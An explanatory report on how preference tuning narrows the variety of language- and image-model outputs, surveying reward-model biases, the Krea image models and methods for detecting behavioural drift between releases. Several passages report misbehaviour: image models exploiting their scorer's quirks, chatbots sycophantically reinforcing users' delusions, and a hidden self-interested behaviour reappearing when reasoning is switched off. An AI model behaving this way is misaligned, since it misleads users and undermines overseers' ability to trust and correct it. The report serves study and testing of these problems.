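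This amplification began in the reward model. Although a quarter of its examples favoured the minority side, it learned a general rule and scored the majority side higher on almost every question. The exact percentages are uncertain because each setting had only one training run and many of the RLHF models put less than half of their probability on the two answer letters the test compared.

A model's default can narrow without a large loss of steerability. When the researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO, its default collapsed almost completely at every penalty strength (β). The model still followed instructions for both sides on more than 80% of questions with β at 2, but on fewer than 25% with β at 0.05. A developer who wants a consistent default could keep much of the model's flexibility, but would have to test both the default and the steerability.

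Dierking and colleagues also propose stance-distribution matching, which lets a developer specify how often each view should appear. An AI judge rates the views in the model's answers during training, and a second penalty grows as their mix moves away from the target. In the ideal case, each view's share is proportional to:

(share under ordinary RLHF)^(1 − α) × (target share)^α

α ranges from 0, when there is no second penalty, to 1, when the output matches the target exactly. Suppose ordinary RLHF would produce one view 99% of the time and the developer wants an even split. If the second penalty has the same weight as the KL penalty, α is 0.5 and the dominant view still appears 91% of the time. If it has nine times the weight, α is 0.9 and the share falls to 61%. In two preliminary tests, the method moved one set of views closer to its target while rewarding a particular side on another.

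### Compared with human variety

A base model is a convenient baseline for measuring losses, but it doesn't necessarily have the right amount of variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares models with people instead. It uses the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. If 75% of people say yes and 25% say no, the collision probability is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. The collision ratio is the model's collision probability divided by the human one. A ratio of 2 means the model offers half as many effective choices as people do, and a ratio below 1 means the model is too varied.

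The researchers asked four small instruction-tuned models to answer questions from three large opinion surveys as members of particular demographic groups. Three models gave answers that were too uniform on every survey, with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to the human level.

The researchers also tested the same four models on programming problems, comparing the structure of 32 generated programs per problem with that of programs people had submitted. Both Gemma models were too uniform, and both Qwen models were too varied. Qwen3.5-4B was too uniform on the surveys but too varied on the code, so a single score for a model's variety could hide errors in opposite directions.

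Supervised fine-tuning on more than roughly 3,000 human survey answers corrected both errors, bringing every model's median ratio within 10% of the human level. But smaller amounts of data pushed Qwen3.5-2B away from its good starting point. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, its ratio rose to 2.22 before recovering.

Even an unbiased dataset can make a model's answers too uniform if it is small. Suppose people split evenly on a question, so the human collision probability is 0.5. A model fitted to a few answers might learn a 60–40 split, and another fitted to different people might learn 40–60. These errors cancel on average, but each model has a collision probability of 0.52. Other errors can make a model's answers too varied, for example when it starts out spreading them more evenly than people do.

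Of these studies, only this one compares models' variety with a human level, so it comes closest to showing when models go past an intended level. But it tested supervised fine-tuning, not preference tuning, so a later round of RLHF or DPO might undo the correction.

### Similar answers from different companies

Switching from one company's model to another's may add little variety to the answers users get. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 models and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. Within a single model, the average similarity between answers to one request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

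Some overlaps were word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Two Qwen models produced identical mottos for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies may use similar training data or train on text written by other models, but they do not determine the cause.

Two answers about iPhone cases will resemble each other whoever writes them. Jiang and colleagues reported a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers, but only as a guide to the scale, and most of those pairs came from different requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, made a stricter comparison between answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and found that 20–32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs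 in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Without answers from people, it is unclear how much of that excess is specific to AI.

The critics also re-examined the original study's best-known example, in which models wrote metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues described two main visual clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models, 80.5% of answers mentioned a river and 13.6% a weaver, and the remaining comparisons ranged from pickpockets to glaciers. In answers from the original study's models, 90.2% mentioned rivers and 3.3% weaving. The models clearly did favour one metaphor, with many rare alternatives.

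The rare alternatives matter because a model that occasionally produces them may do so more often if asked. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased the measured variety. Changing the sampling method was less effective. When Jiang and colleagues tried a sampling method designed to increase variety, 61.2% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

Similarity between companies' models also makes it harder to attribute a new habit to a correction. If several companies' models begin favouring the same phrase at about the same time, shared training data is a more likely cause than one company's attempt to remove an older phrase.

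### The direction of a new default

Narrowing makes a default much easier to notice. If a model opens 30% of its answers with a compliment, a user has about a 3% chance of seeing that opening in three separate chats in a row. At 90%, the chance is 73%. If a correction replaces compliments with curtness and also narrows the model's outputs, users will notice the new habit quickly and may think the tone has changed more than it has.

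Embedding distance, the Vendi score and the collision ratio don't show which habit dominates a model's replies, because sixteen identical flattering replies get the same score as sixteen identical curt ones.

In experiments by Dierking and colleagues, the same training method produced an almost complete default on whichever side the examples favoured. This suggests that correcting flattery with only blunt examples risks a reversal, while using only neutral examples is more likely to produce a model that is always neutral. Further training can also restore variety, as it did when Olmo's developers fine-tuned its Instruct branch on broader data. None of these studies followed a habit through a correction from one public release to the next, so they can't show how often narrowing and reversal occur together.

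## Image models: lost variety and attempts to remove the AI look

AI pictures often share a recognisable look. The blog post *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) describes it as shiny and bright, with waxy skin and too much bokeh (soft background blur). Preference tuning can strengthen this look and make a model's faces, styles and layouts more alike. Krea, which makes image tools, has twice trained a model to avoid the look. This is the clearest case of a developer deliberately replacing a visual default.

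### Why reward models favour glossy pictures

*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how reward models for pictures have changed. Older ones, such as PickScore and HPS-v2, start from a model such as CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches a caption, and are retrained on people's choices between pictures. Newer ones, such as HPSv3, start from a larger vision-language model, which handles pictures and text together. These newer models are more accurate but cost more to run.

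*Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a set of notes on an article by Krea, lists the biases of several widely used image scorers. These scorers favour portraits of women, soft focus and high brightness, and have difficulty ranking pictures from today's stronger models. Many work on small, low-resolution copies, which may hide the difference between natural and waxy skin.

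A reward model can also give a high score to a picture that ignores the prompt. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows a picture that was supposed to be minimalist but came out oily and over-rendered. A person gave it a low score, but the reward model HPS-v2.1 gave it a high one. When the researchers added "realistic" to the prompt of a glossy picture, the picture's score dropped.

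Averaging people's tastes can produce the same blandness even without a faulty scorer. Suppose half of users rate a stark picture 9 out of 10 and a lavish one 3, and the other half do the reverse. Both pictures average 6. A smooth, inoffensive picture that everyone rates 6.5 has a higher average than either, though it is nobody's favourite.

Some reward models also leave out much of the disagreement among raters. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, criticise how the makers of HPSv3 collected their data. Raters first had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time, and the makers then trained only on pairs where confidence in the raters' agreement exceeded 95%. This removes careless ratings, but it also removes pairs on which careful people disagree, so the remaining data makes taste look more uniform than it is.

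Preference tuning isn't the only source of the AI look. *Krea 2 Technical Report* (Lee, Millon and colleagues, June 2026) mentions high saturation and texture problems in early versions of the model, before any preference tuning. The team used supervised fine-tuning on a small, hand-picked set of pictures to reduce these problems.

### Asking for an unattractive picture

Guo and colleagues tested how image models handle explicit requests for qualities that most people would call flaws. They used a language model to rewrite 300 ordinary captions so that each requested two to four unconventional qualities, such as heavy blur, clashing colours or a gloomy mood. Each image model generated one picture from each original caption and one from its rewrite. The researchers then used a large vision-language model to judge which picture better matched the rewritten prompt, and its ratings agreed well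 with people's (0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The reward models had to pick the better match from the same pairs. CLIP, which has no preference tuning, was correct 91% of the time. PickScore was correct 85% of the time, HPS-v2.1 57% and HPSv3 38%, which is worse than chance. PickScore and HPS-v2.1 both derive from CLIP, so CLIP's higher score suggests that preference training, not the difficulty of the prompts, made them less accurate.

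HPSv3 did even worse on anger. The researchers edited pictures of happy people to make them look angry, trying to keep everything else the same. When the prompt asked for anger, HPSv3 scored the happy version higher 81% of the time.

The researchers also ran a test with 2,928 real photographs that had deliberate blur, grain or extreme exposure. For each one, they generated a clean picture of the same subject from a caption that left out the effect. HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15, even though the prompt used for scoring requested the effect. An AI model made all the clean pictures, so part of the gap may exist because HPSv3 gives higher scores to AI-generated images, whether or not they are clean.

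But *HPSv3* (2025), which introduced the reward model, reports that image models trained on it exploited their scorer's quirks less than models trained on ImageReward, PickScore or HPS-v2. Both findings can be right, because a scorer that captures popular taste more accurately may also penalise unpopular requests more consistently.

### How much variety tuning removed

Chen and colleagues built a test called DivGenBench to measure the loss of variety. It has 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four qualities:

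- **Identity.** The prompts request portraits of people of different ages, ethnicities and genders, with features such as arched eyebrows. The score is the average cosine similarity between a face-recognition model's embeddings of the faces. Lower is better.
- **Style.** The prompts name 27 art styles. For each generated picture, a program finds the most similar painting in a large collection, then estimates what share of the collection the model could match if it kept drawing. Dividing by the result for a separate set of real paintings gives the score, so 1 means as much variety as the real paintings.
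- **Layout.** The prompts request two to five objects of one kind. A detector draws a box around each object, and the score is 1 minus the average overlap between the boxes in different pictures from the same prompt.
- **Tone.** The prompts specify brightness, contrast or saturation. The score adds together the standard deviations of all three across the pictures.

The researchers tuned FLUX.1 Dev, an open image model from Black Forest Labs, to score highly on HPS-v2.1. They used three existing methods (DanceGRPO, Flow-GRPO and SRPO) and their own, D²-Align. The last two columns show the HPS-v2.1 score and the result on GenEval, a separate test of whether pictures contain what is described in the prompt.

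| Model | Face similarity | Style | Layout | Tone | HPS-v2.1 | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Dev | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.310 | 0.663 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 | 0.361 | 0.522 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 | 0.367 | 0.517 |
| SRPO | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 | 0.296 | 0.623 |
| D²-Align | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 | 0.343 | 0.636 |

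Flow-GRPO achieved the highest reward and lost the most variety. Its style score fell by three-quarters and its tone score by 59%. Both Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO produced nearly identical faces for different portrait prompts and kept the same finish when prompted for dark or black-and-white pictures.

People also noticed the loss of variety. Twenty evaluators chose the model that best reflected the requested variety in 80 sets of pictures. For tone, they chose the original FLUX 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%.

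Much of this is a loss of steerability rather than a narrower default, because the style and tone prompts explicitly ask for different results. The layout test comes closest to measuring a default, because it compares pictures made from the same prompt, which doesn't specify where the objects go. Flow-GRPO's score on this test fell by about 31%.

### Correcting the reward instead of weakening it

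The usual remedies are a stronger KL penalty or a second reward. When Chen and colleagues added a CLIP reward for matching the prompt, Flow-GRPO's style score rose from 0.044 to 0.133 and its tone score from 0.168 to 0.316, but both remained below the original model's scores.

If a reward model scores the wrong pictures higher, weakening the reward still tunes the image model toward them, only less strongly. Suppose people rate a matte picture 0.2 points above a glossy one, but the reward model adds a bonus of 0.5 for shine, so the glossy picture scores 0.3 higher. If the image model starts out equally likely to draw either and β is 0.1, ideal tuning makes 95% of the pictures glossy. Halving the whole reward reduces that to 82%, while removing the bonus reduces it to 12%.

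D²-Align tries to remove the bonus. HPS-v2.1 scores a picture by the cosine similarity between its embedding and the prompt's. The method changes the prompt's embedding, e, using a learned list of numbers, b:

e₊ = normalise(e + b)

e₋ = normalise(e − b)

corrected prompt = e₋ + 1.5 × (e₊ − e₋)

"Normalise" means scaling a list to a standard length. The factor of 1.5 moves the prompt from e₋ to e₊ and then half that distance further. This works like adding "realistic" to the prompt, except that training finds the direction instead of a person choosing a word.

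The researchers first froze the image model and adjusted b for 3,000 steps so that the model's existing pictures scored as highly as possible. They then froze b and trained the image model on the corrected reward for 20 steps. The first stage raises the scores of pictures that the original model already draws, so extra gloss may add less to the reward.

The main comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the correction. DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO had 300 training steps, while D²-Align's image model had only 20. SRPO also had 20 steps, and it too kept much of its variety. A step can change a model more in one method than in another, but the difference in training length still makes the results hard to interpret.

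A second experiment is more convincing. The researchers put the corrected reward into DanceGRPO and kept its other settings unchanged. The style score rose from 0.130 to 0.205 and the tone score from 0.259 to 0.437, while face similarity fell from 0.348 to 0.278. GenEval recovered from 0.522 to 0.641. The HPS-v2.1 score fell from 0.361 to 0.319, as one would expect if the old score was partly due to gloss.

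The tone score of 0.437 is higher than the original model's 0.408. DivGenBench gives higher scores for more spread and has no target level, so the dark pictures may now be too dark and the bright ones too bright. All of these methods used reinforcement learning, so the results don't show how much variety DPO would remove from an image model.

### FLUX.1 Krea and a chosen taste

Krea and Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1 Krea on 31 July 2025. The Decoder's *BFL and Krea release FLUX.1 Krea* quotes the announcement's promise of "No 'AI look', no blown-out highlights". According to Guo and colleagues, Krea tuned the model to its own team's preferences rather than to a general standard of beauty.

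*FLUX 1 Krea*, which appears to reproduce Krea's article, argues under the heading "The Art of Mode Collapse" that pretraining should teach the model as many styles and subjects as possible, and that later training gives it most of its aesthetic character. On this view, tuning is meant to narrow the model's range somewhat, and the developer has to choose a good aesthetic to narrow it to. FLUX.1 Krea therefore deliberately replaced one default with another.

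Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* describes the model as "opinionated" and its pictures as more diverse. Both descriptions could be true if the pictures vary in subject and composition but share a distinctive finish. Checking this would require generating many pictures from the same plain prompts with FLUX.1 Dev and FLUX.1 Krea and comparing how much each model's pictures vary. The company also reports that people preferred the model to earlier open ones and rated it about level with the closed FLUX1.1 [pro], but it gives no figures.

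Guo and colleagues independently compared how well the models follow unusual requests. The second column of the table shows how far a picture's HPSv3 score fell when the prompt requested unconventional qualities. A larger fall suggests the model moved further from its polished default. The other columns show how clearly the model's faces expressed the requested emotion, as scored by BLIP, an image-and-text model without preference tuning. DanceFlux is a version of FLUX.1 Dev tuned with DanceGRPO, and Nano Banana is a closed Google model.

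| Model | Fall in HPSv3 score | Angry | Fearful | Sad | Happy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Dev | 3.2 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| DanceFlux | 1.1 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| FLUX.1 Krea | 4.4 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Nano Banana | 9.4 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

DanceFlux generated happy faces well but often gave people a neutral or cheerful expression when the prompt asked for a negative one. In about 64% of cases, the picture it generated for an unconventional prompt matched that prompt no better than its ordinary picture did. This is consistent with the loss Chen and colleagues measured after tuning the same base model with the same method.

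FLUX.1 Krea followed unconventional prompts better than FLUX.1 Dev, and its images showed every emotion except fear more clearly. That includes happiness, so Krea's correction didn't replace forced cheerfulness with gloom. However, Krea started from a rawer version of the model than FLUX.1 Dev. Guo and colleagues suggest that the starting point, lighter tuning or the narrower choice of taste could explain the result, but their test can't separate these explanations.

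A developer who used HPSv3, a popular reward model, to check such a correction could reach the wrong conclusion. In a conference poster, Guo, Qian and colleagues describe giving DanceFlux and FLUX.1 Krea the same prompts about subjects such as war, pollution and censorship. DanceFlux's pictures were polished and softened the criticism, while FLUX.1 Krea's kept it. HPSv3 scored DanceFlux's picture higher in all 20 pairs.

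### Krea 2 and the return to variety

Krea promoted FLUX.1 Krea as an opinionated model. Less than a year later, when introducing its next model, Krea complained that other image models tend to produce something "polished, safe, and nice", and said it wanted its technology to feel "unopinionated" (*Introducing Krea 2*, 2026). Krea has since retired FLUX.1 Krea, according to its product updates.

The change of slogan doesn't show that the pictures changed direction. Krea built its second model from scratch, so the two differ in data and architecture as well as intended style. Krea may also have wanted variety both times and learned that one strong taste, even a good one, was too restrictive.

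Lee and colleagues tried to preserve variety from the start. They excluded AI-generated pictures from pretraining because even a small proportion biased the model's output. They also limited the use of automatic quality scores, which can be low for a photograph with deliberate motion blur. In pretraining, they could remove a picture for a very low score, but they didn't sample high-scoring pictures more often.

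With several mixtures of preference data, direct preference optimization (DPO) made both the preferred and the rejected images less likely. This problem, called likelihood displacement, also occurs in language models.

This is useful when both pictures are worse than what the model normally draws, but Lee and colleagues found that this isn't always true of preference data. The model drifted from what it had learned in pretraining, and fine-grained visual artifacts appeared late in training. Their variant of DPO, called STPO, adds a second training term to limit the drift. The report doesn't give STPO's formula or compare the variety of pictures before and after either method.

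Krea's prompt expander caused a second loss of variety. The image model was trained on long captions, but users often type only a few words, so the expander, a language model, first turns a short request into a detailed description. A similar rewriting step may explain Gemini's pictures of people, though Google never confirmed using one.

Krea first trained the expander on pairs of short requests and full captions. It then used reinforcement learning to reward attractive pictures that kept to the user's request. Lee and colleagues warn that an expander trained this way can settle on a single safe style that scores well. To counter this, they added a reward for visual differences among the pictures in a group.

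They also tried gradually reducing the variety reward during training. The pictures quickly became less varied once its weight was too small, so they kept the reward active throughout. A simplified example shows why the change can be sudden. Suppose a group of pictures in the safe style scores 0.10 higher for attractiveness than a varied group. A variety reward of 0.12 puts the varied group ahead by 0.02. If it falls to 0.08, the safe group leads by 0.02, and training then favours that group every time.

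The expander also complicates any outside test of Krea 2. If someone types "a fox" and gets eight similar foxes, the image model may lack variety, or the expander may have given it eight similar descriptions. Comparing the image model's results with the expander on and off would show which.

Outsiders can make part of this comparison because Krea has published an early version of the model, which Krea's *Krea 2 Raw* (2026) describes as the base version from before additional post-training. Nobody appears to have published a comparison between it and a finished version, similar to the one Karouzos and colleagues made for Olmo 3. Cloudflare's *Krea 2 Large* attributes that version's rawer, more textured pictures to "softer post-training", but it is a product description with no measurements. Krea 2 ranks among the top ten models on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, but this doesn't show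 whether its pictures are varied, since a model can rank highly with one consistently attractive style.

### The yellow tint in ChatGPT's pictures

*GPT-ImgEval* (2025), a test of GPT-4o's image generation, reported a "noticeable warm color bias". When the prompt didn't specify colours, the pictures tended towards yellow, orange and warm light.

Users worked out their own corrections. TechRadar's *Tired of that yellow tint in ChatGPT images* offers a short program that shifts the colours back towards neutral. Freepik's *Fixing OpenAI’s color bias with simple RGB scaling* multiplies the red, green and blue values of every pixel by separate fixed factors. The company tried a range of factors and chose those that gave the smallest error.

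The tint seems to have disappeared in a later version. A post on fal, a site that hosts image models, says GPT Image 1.5 still had a warm cast but GPT Image 2 produces neutral whites and keeps cool light cool. This is one writer's impression, supported by unnamed analysts, rather than a measurement. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (September 2026) promised "more natural lighting" but didn't mention a tint.

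There is no evidence that OpenAI overshot and made the pictures too cold. Nobody appears to have tested for it by measuring the same neutral objects across versions, so a small shift towards blue could have gone unnoticed. Users could also cause a blue shift by applying a correction meant for an old model's images to a new model's. For example, a filter that increases blue by 15% would change a neutral grey with red, green and blue all at 128 by raising its blue to 147.

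### One good picture or several different ones

A strong default can be the right choice for someone who wants one good picture and doesn't want to describe its lighting. Suppose a user would rate every picture from model A 7 out of 10, but would rate one in five of model B's pictures 9 and the rest 5. Model B's average is 5.8, so someone who generates a single picture should choose A.

B becomes the better choice if the user generates several pictures and keeps the best. With four pictures from B, the chance of at least one 9 is 59%, and the best picture averages 7.4. The best of four pictures from A is still a 7. Lee and colleagues similarly describe models with narrow default styles as effective for production but poor for creative exploration. The same narrowing could therefore be an improvement in a chat app that shows one picture and a fault in a design tool that shows many.

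Guo and colleagues accept that a system may reasonably follow general taste by default, but they object to a default so strong that it overrides an explicit request. A bright, sharp picture is not better for someone who asked for a bleak, blurred photograph, whatever score the reward model gives it.

Guo and colleagues dispute the idea that a model should avoid blur and distortion because they are technical flaws. They argue that, of the qualities they tested, only low clarity could plausibly count as a flaw, and that photographers often use even that to convey movement or mood. They also point out that Edvard Munch's *The Scream* gets 5.23 from HPSv3, while typical AI pictures that rate highly for beauty get 10 to 15.

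Nano Banana weakens the argument that developers must choose between attractive defaults and following instructions. Guo and colleagues report that it does well on conventional pictures, and that its HPSv3 score fell more than any other model's when they asked for unconventional ones, which suggests it followed those requests. Outsiders can't inspect how Google tuned it, so the results show that a model can do both but not how to build one.

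Guo and colleagues also worry that if people come to expect polished pictures, they may stop asking for anything else, and their later ratings will train the next model towards the same look. Making models follow prompts more closely wouldn't be enough to resolve this. The researchers call it "reversed alignment", because people adapt to the model. They didn't test whether users' tastes change, so the feedback loop remains a hypothesis.

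Krea 2's image tool lets users control how much a batch of pictures varies, from a cohesive set to one with a wide range of colours, details and styles.

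## How to detect a default that swings between releases

An outsider could run one fixed test on the next few releases of any model, though nobody did this for every version of ChatGPT as its tone changed. The basic method is to ask each version the same questions, measure how much a single version's answers vary when the questions are repeated, and count only differences between versions that are larger than that variation.

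### The prime-number test of 2023

A well-known early comparison shows how easily detection can go wrong. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One test asked whether numbers such as 17,077 were prime. GPT-4 got 97.6% of 500 numbers right in March but only 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had deteriorated.

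GPT-4 seemed to lose its ability to identify primes between its March and June versions, but its default guess had flipped and the test contained only prime numbers. The blog post *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* reports a test of 500 numbers that weren't prime. The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "not prime", mostly without checking for divisors.

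Chen and colleagues later tested both models on 500 primes and 500 non-primes. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Their results probably differ from the blog post's because their randomly chosen non-primes included easy ones such as 16,450, while the blog post left out numbers with a factor below 30. GPT-4 had also stopped writing out its reasoning, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4.

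### Setting up a fair comparison

The tester needs several hundred prompts that neither invite the behaviour nor rule it out. For flattery, these could be ordinary questions. *RADE* (2026), a proposal for managing deployed models, recommends testing each update on a permanent set of prompts and a fresh one. The permanent set can be public so that others can repeat the test. The fresh set should be secret, but running it sends the prompts to the developer's servers, so the tester needs a new set for each release. The tester should also run each new set on the previous version while it is still available, because otherwise a difference between releases might come from the prompts.

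Where possible, the tester should request a dated snapshot, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, because a name like gpt-5-chat-latest can point to a different model next month. Wu and colleagues advise recording the exact model name and time, the system prompt, any earlier conversation, and the reasoning and sampling settings. These settings should stay the same for each release, although the same temperature may produce different amounts of randomness in two models.

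Repeating each prompt a few times is useful, but adding more prompts usually helps more. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) asked ten models about moral dilemmas in many wordings and repeated the questions. The models gave an identical answer to a repeated wording in 40% of cases. In a typical setup, chance variation between repeats explained only about 10% of the differences between wordings. Collecting five answers to each of 400 prompts is therefore usually more informative than collecting 50 answers to each of 40.

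The tester then needs to know how much the results vary by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measures this by sampling the same model twice and comparing the two samples as if they came from different versions. Across 40 model setups, the samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points on a test of self-interested behaviour. The 95% confidence interval wrongly indicated a change in 2 of the 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance.

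Kaplan used 30 questions in six wordings each. Answers to six wordings of one question tend to be alike, so the analysis counts each question, not each answer, as an independent piece of evidence. It also compares the two versions' answers to the same question, which removes much of the variation between easy and hard questions. The smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time is:

smallest detectable change = 2.8 × standard error

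The standard error measures how much a result varies by chance, and halving it takes four times as many questions. With 30 questions, Kaplan could detect changes as small as about 3 points in a model that already gave the desired answer 95% of the time. For models with more mixed answers, the smallest detectable change was 6.5 to 11 points. A finding of "no significant change" should therefore include the largest change the test could have missed.

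If another AI model scores the answers, its errors will largely cancel out when it makes the same ones for both versions. But a commercial judge may change too. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a dated snapshot of GPT-4o as an evaluator and measured its influence on another system's preferences. The average score was 1.176 over eight runs in May 2026 and exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers concluded that OpenAI had silently updated the snapshot, though they couldn't inspect it. An open model on the tester's own computer is a safer judge because nobody else can replace it. The tester should also use it to score the old and new answers together.

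### Changes that do not come from a new model

Testing through the programming interface (API) avoids ChatGPT's system prompt, memory and other product features, but most people use the app. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested both. They had another AI model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas for 20 turns, and people graded the chatbot's replies. In the app, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour, such as sycophancy and reinforcing delusions, as GPT-5. Through the API, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much as it did in the app, while GPT-5 showed somewhat less. Testing only through the API would have made the improvement look about twice as large as it was in the app.

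Both tests are therefore worth running, with new accounts and temporary chats in the app to limit personalisation. If the app's answers change and the API's don't, the likely cause is the system prompt or another part of the product. If both change, the model is the more likely cause, but the developer may also have changed the software that runs it.

Some products send requests to several models, and a routing error can look like a change in a model's default. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) mentions routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests. Suppose the intended model flatters users in 5% of its answers and a second model does so in 50%. If 16% of requests go to the second model by mistake, the measured rate rises to 12.2%, although neither model has changed.

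Developers also replace models without changing their names. Xiaomi did this with MiMo-V2.6-Pro three days after its launch, but announced the exact time of the switch. Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-5 under the same API name in August and October 2025 and found that its balance of harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. The tester should therefore repeat the test between releases as well as after them.

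Cheap methods can show when a full test is worth running. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses the token probabilities that some APIs return, and can detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the model's output. It uses prompts that leave the model close to switching between two outputs, where a slight change is easiest to see, and costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best method of this kind. Both methods can detect that a model has changed, but not whether it has become colder or warmer.

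Much day-to-day variation is temporary. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) asked chatbots to score the same presidential actions over 25 days. For four of the setups, scores 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62 on average. Most of that difference appeared after one day, and the next 24 days added only 0.06 to 0.14. Someone who compared only the first and last days would have greatly overestimated the drift.

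The reasoning setting can matter even more. Kaplan fine-tuned a small Qwen model on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on good advice. The harmful training reduced the share of well-behaved answers on the self-interest test by 30.4 percentage points with reasoning off, but by only 1.2 points with reasoning on, which was within the noise. If a company shortens its model's reasoning to save money, a hidden behavior could appear without any further training.

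### Opposite faults and loss of variety

A test for overcorrection should measure both the habit and its opposite, as the yielding and updating tests do for sycophancy. A refusal test should include harmless requests that the model should answer and harmful ones that it should refuse. For tone, judges could count unearned praise and needless curtness separately, because a single scale from cold to warm would give the same average to a model that is always neutral and one that is gushing half the time and rude the other half.

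*RADE* suggests measuring change between versions by the share of prompts whose outcome changes, for example from a refusal to an answer. This can reveal changes that cancel out in the average. If a new version starts refusing 10 of 100 prompts and stops refusing 10 others, the refusal rate stays the same but 20% of the outcomes have changed.

Chance can also produce a large score on this measure. If a model randomly opens half its answers with praise, two samples from the same version will disagree on about half the prompts. The tester should therefore compare the score between versions with the score between two samples from one version.

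A diversity score, such as the Vendi score, shows whether the answers have also become more alike. The tester should sample the same number of answers per prompt from each release, because the Vendi score can't exceed the number of answers. Used with the counts of praise and curtness, the score helps to distinguish answers that have become less varied from a default that has reversed.

Testers can run the same kind of test on image models. To check for a colour tint, for example, they could ask each version for a white mug on a grey table and measure the mug's colour.

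### Searching for habits that nobody listed

A fixed list can't include a tic that nobody has noticed yet. OpenAI counted goblins in GPT-5.1's answers only because a researcher happened to see a few. An open search instead looks for any differences between two sets of answers.

The simplest method is to count words. Scientific American's *Each AI Chatbot Has Its Own Distinctive Writing Style* describes an analysis of short texts that ChatGPT and Gemini wrote about diabetes. The analysis used Burrows's Delta, which measures how much two sets of text differ in how often they use common words. A sample of ChatGPT's texts had a distance of 0.92 from ChatGPT's full set and 1.49 from Gemini's. The sample was drawn from ChatGPT's full set, which partly explains the closer match, but the two chatbots' phrases also differed clearly. "High blood sugar" appeared 158 times in Gemini's texts and 25 times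 in ChatGPT's.

Word searches produce many false alarms. If a tester compares 10,000 words at the usual 5% significance level, about 500 will seem to have changed even if none has. Wu and colleagues recommend finding suspicious patterns in one sample and testing them in another. At the same level, about 25 of the 500 false alarms would pass the second test, so that test needs a stricter threshold.

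Word counts miss traits such as friendliness, which an AI model can look for. In *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024), a language model reads pairs of answers and proposes ways they differ, such as formal versus friendly. Two other models then score each pair on each trait. The program drops any trait if their scores disagree too often or if it barely separates the two sets of answers, then repeats the search on the pairs whose answers it still can't tell apart.

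VibeCheck recovered most of a list of ten differences that people had found between human and ChatGPT answers, but it missed ChatGPT's tendency to make up facts and its narrow focus on the literal question. On another set of answers, the traits VibeCheck found could be used to tell Llama 3 from GPT-4 with 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

A cheaper approach is to use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of them corresponding to recognisable concepts. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) passed finished texts through one reader model and compared how often each feature appeared. This works even if nobody can inspect the model that wrote the texts.

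They tested it on film descriptions from different genres and answers in different tones. A judge gave 1 point if a feature matched the known difference, 0.5 if it was related and 0 if it was unrelated. Scores averaged 0.75 for genre and 0.8 for tone. Searches that relied entirely on language models cost two to eight times as much.

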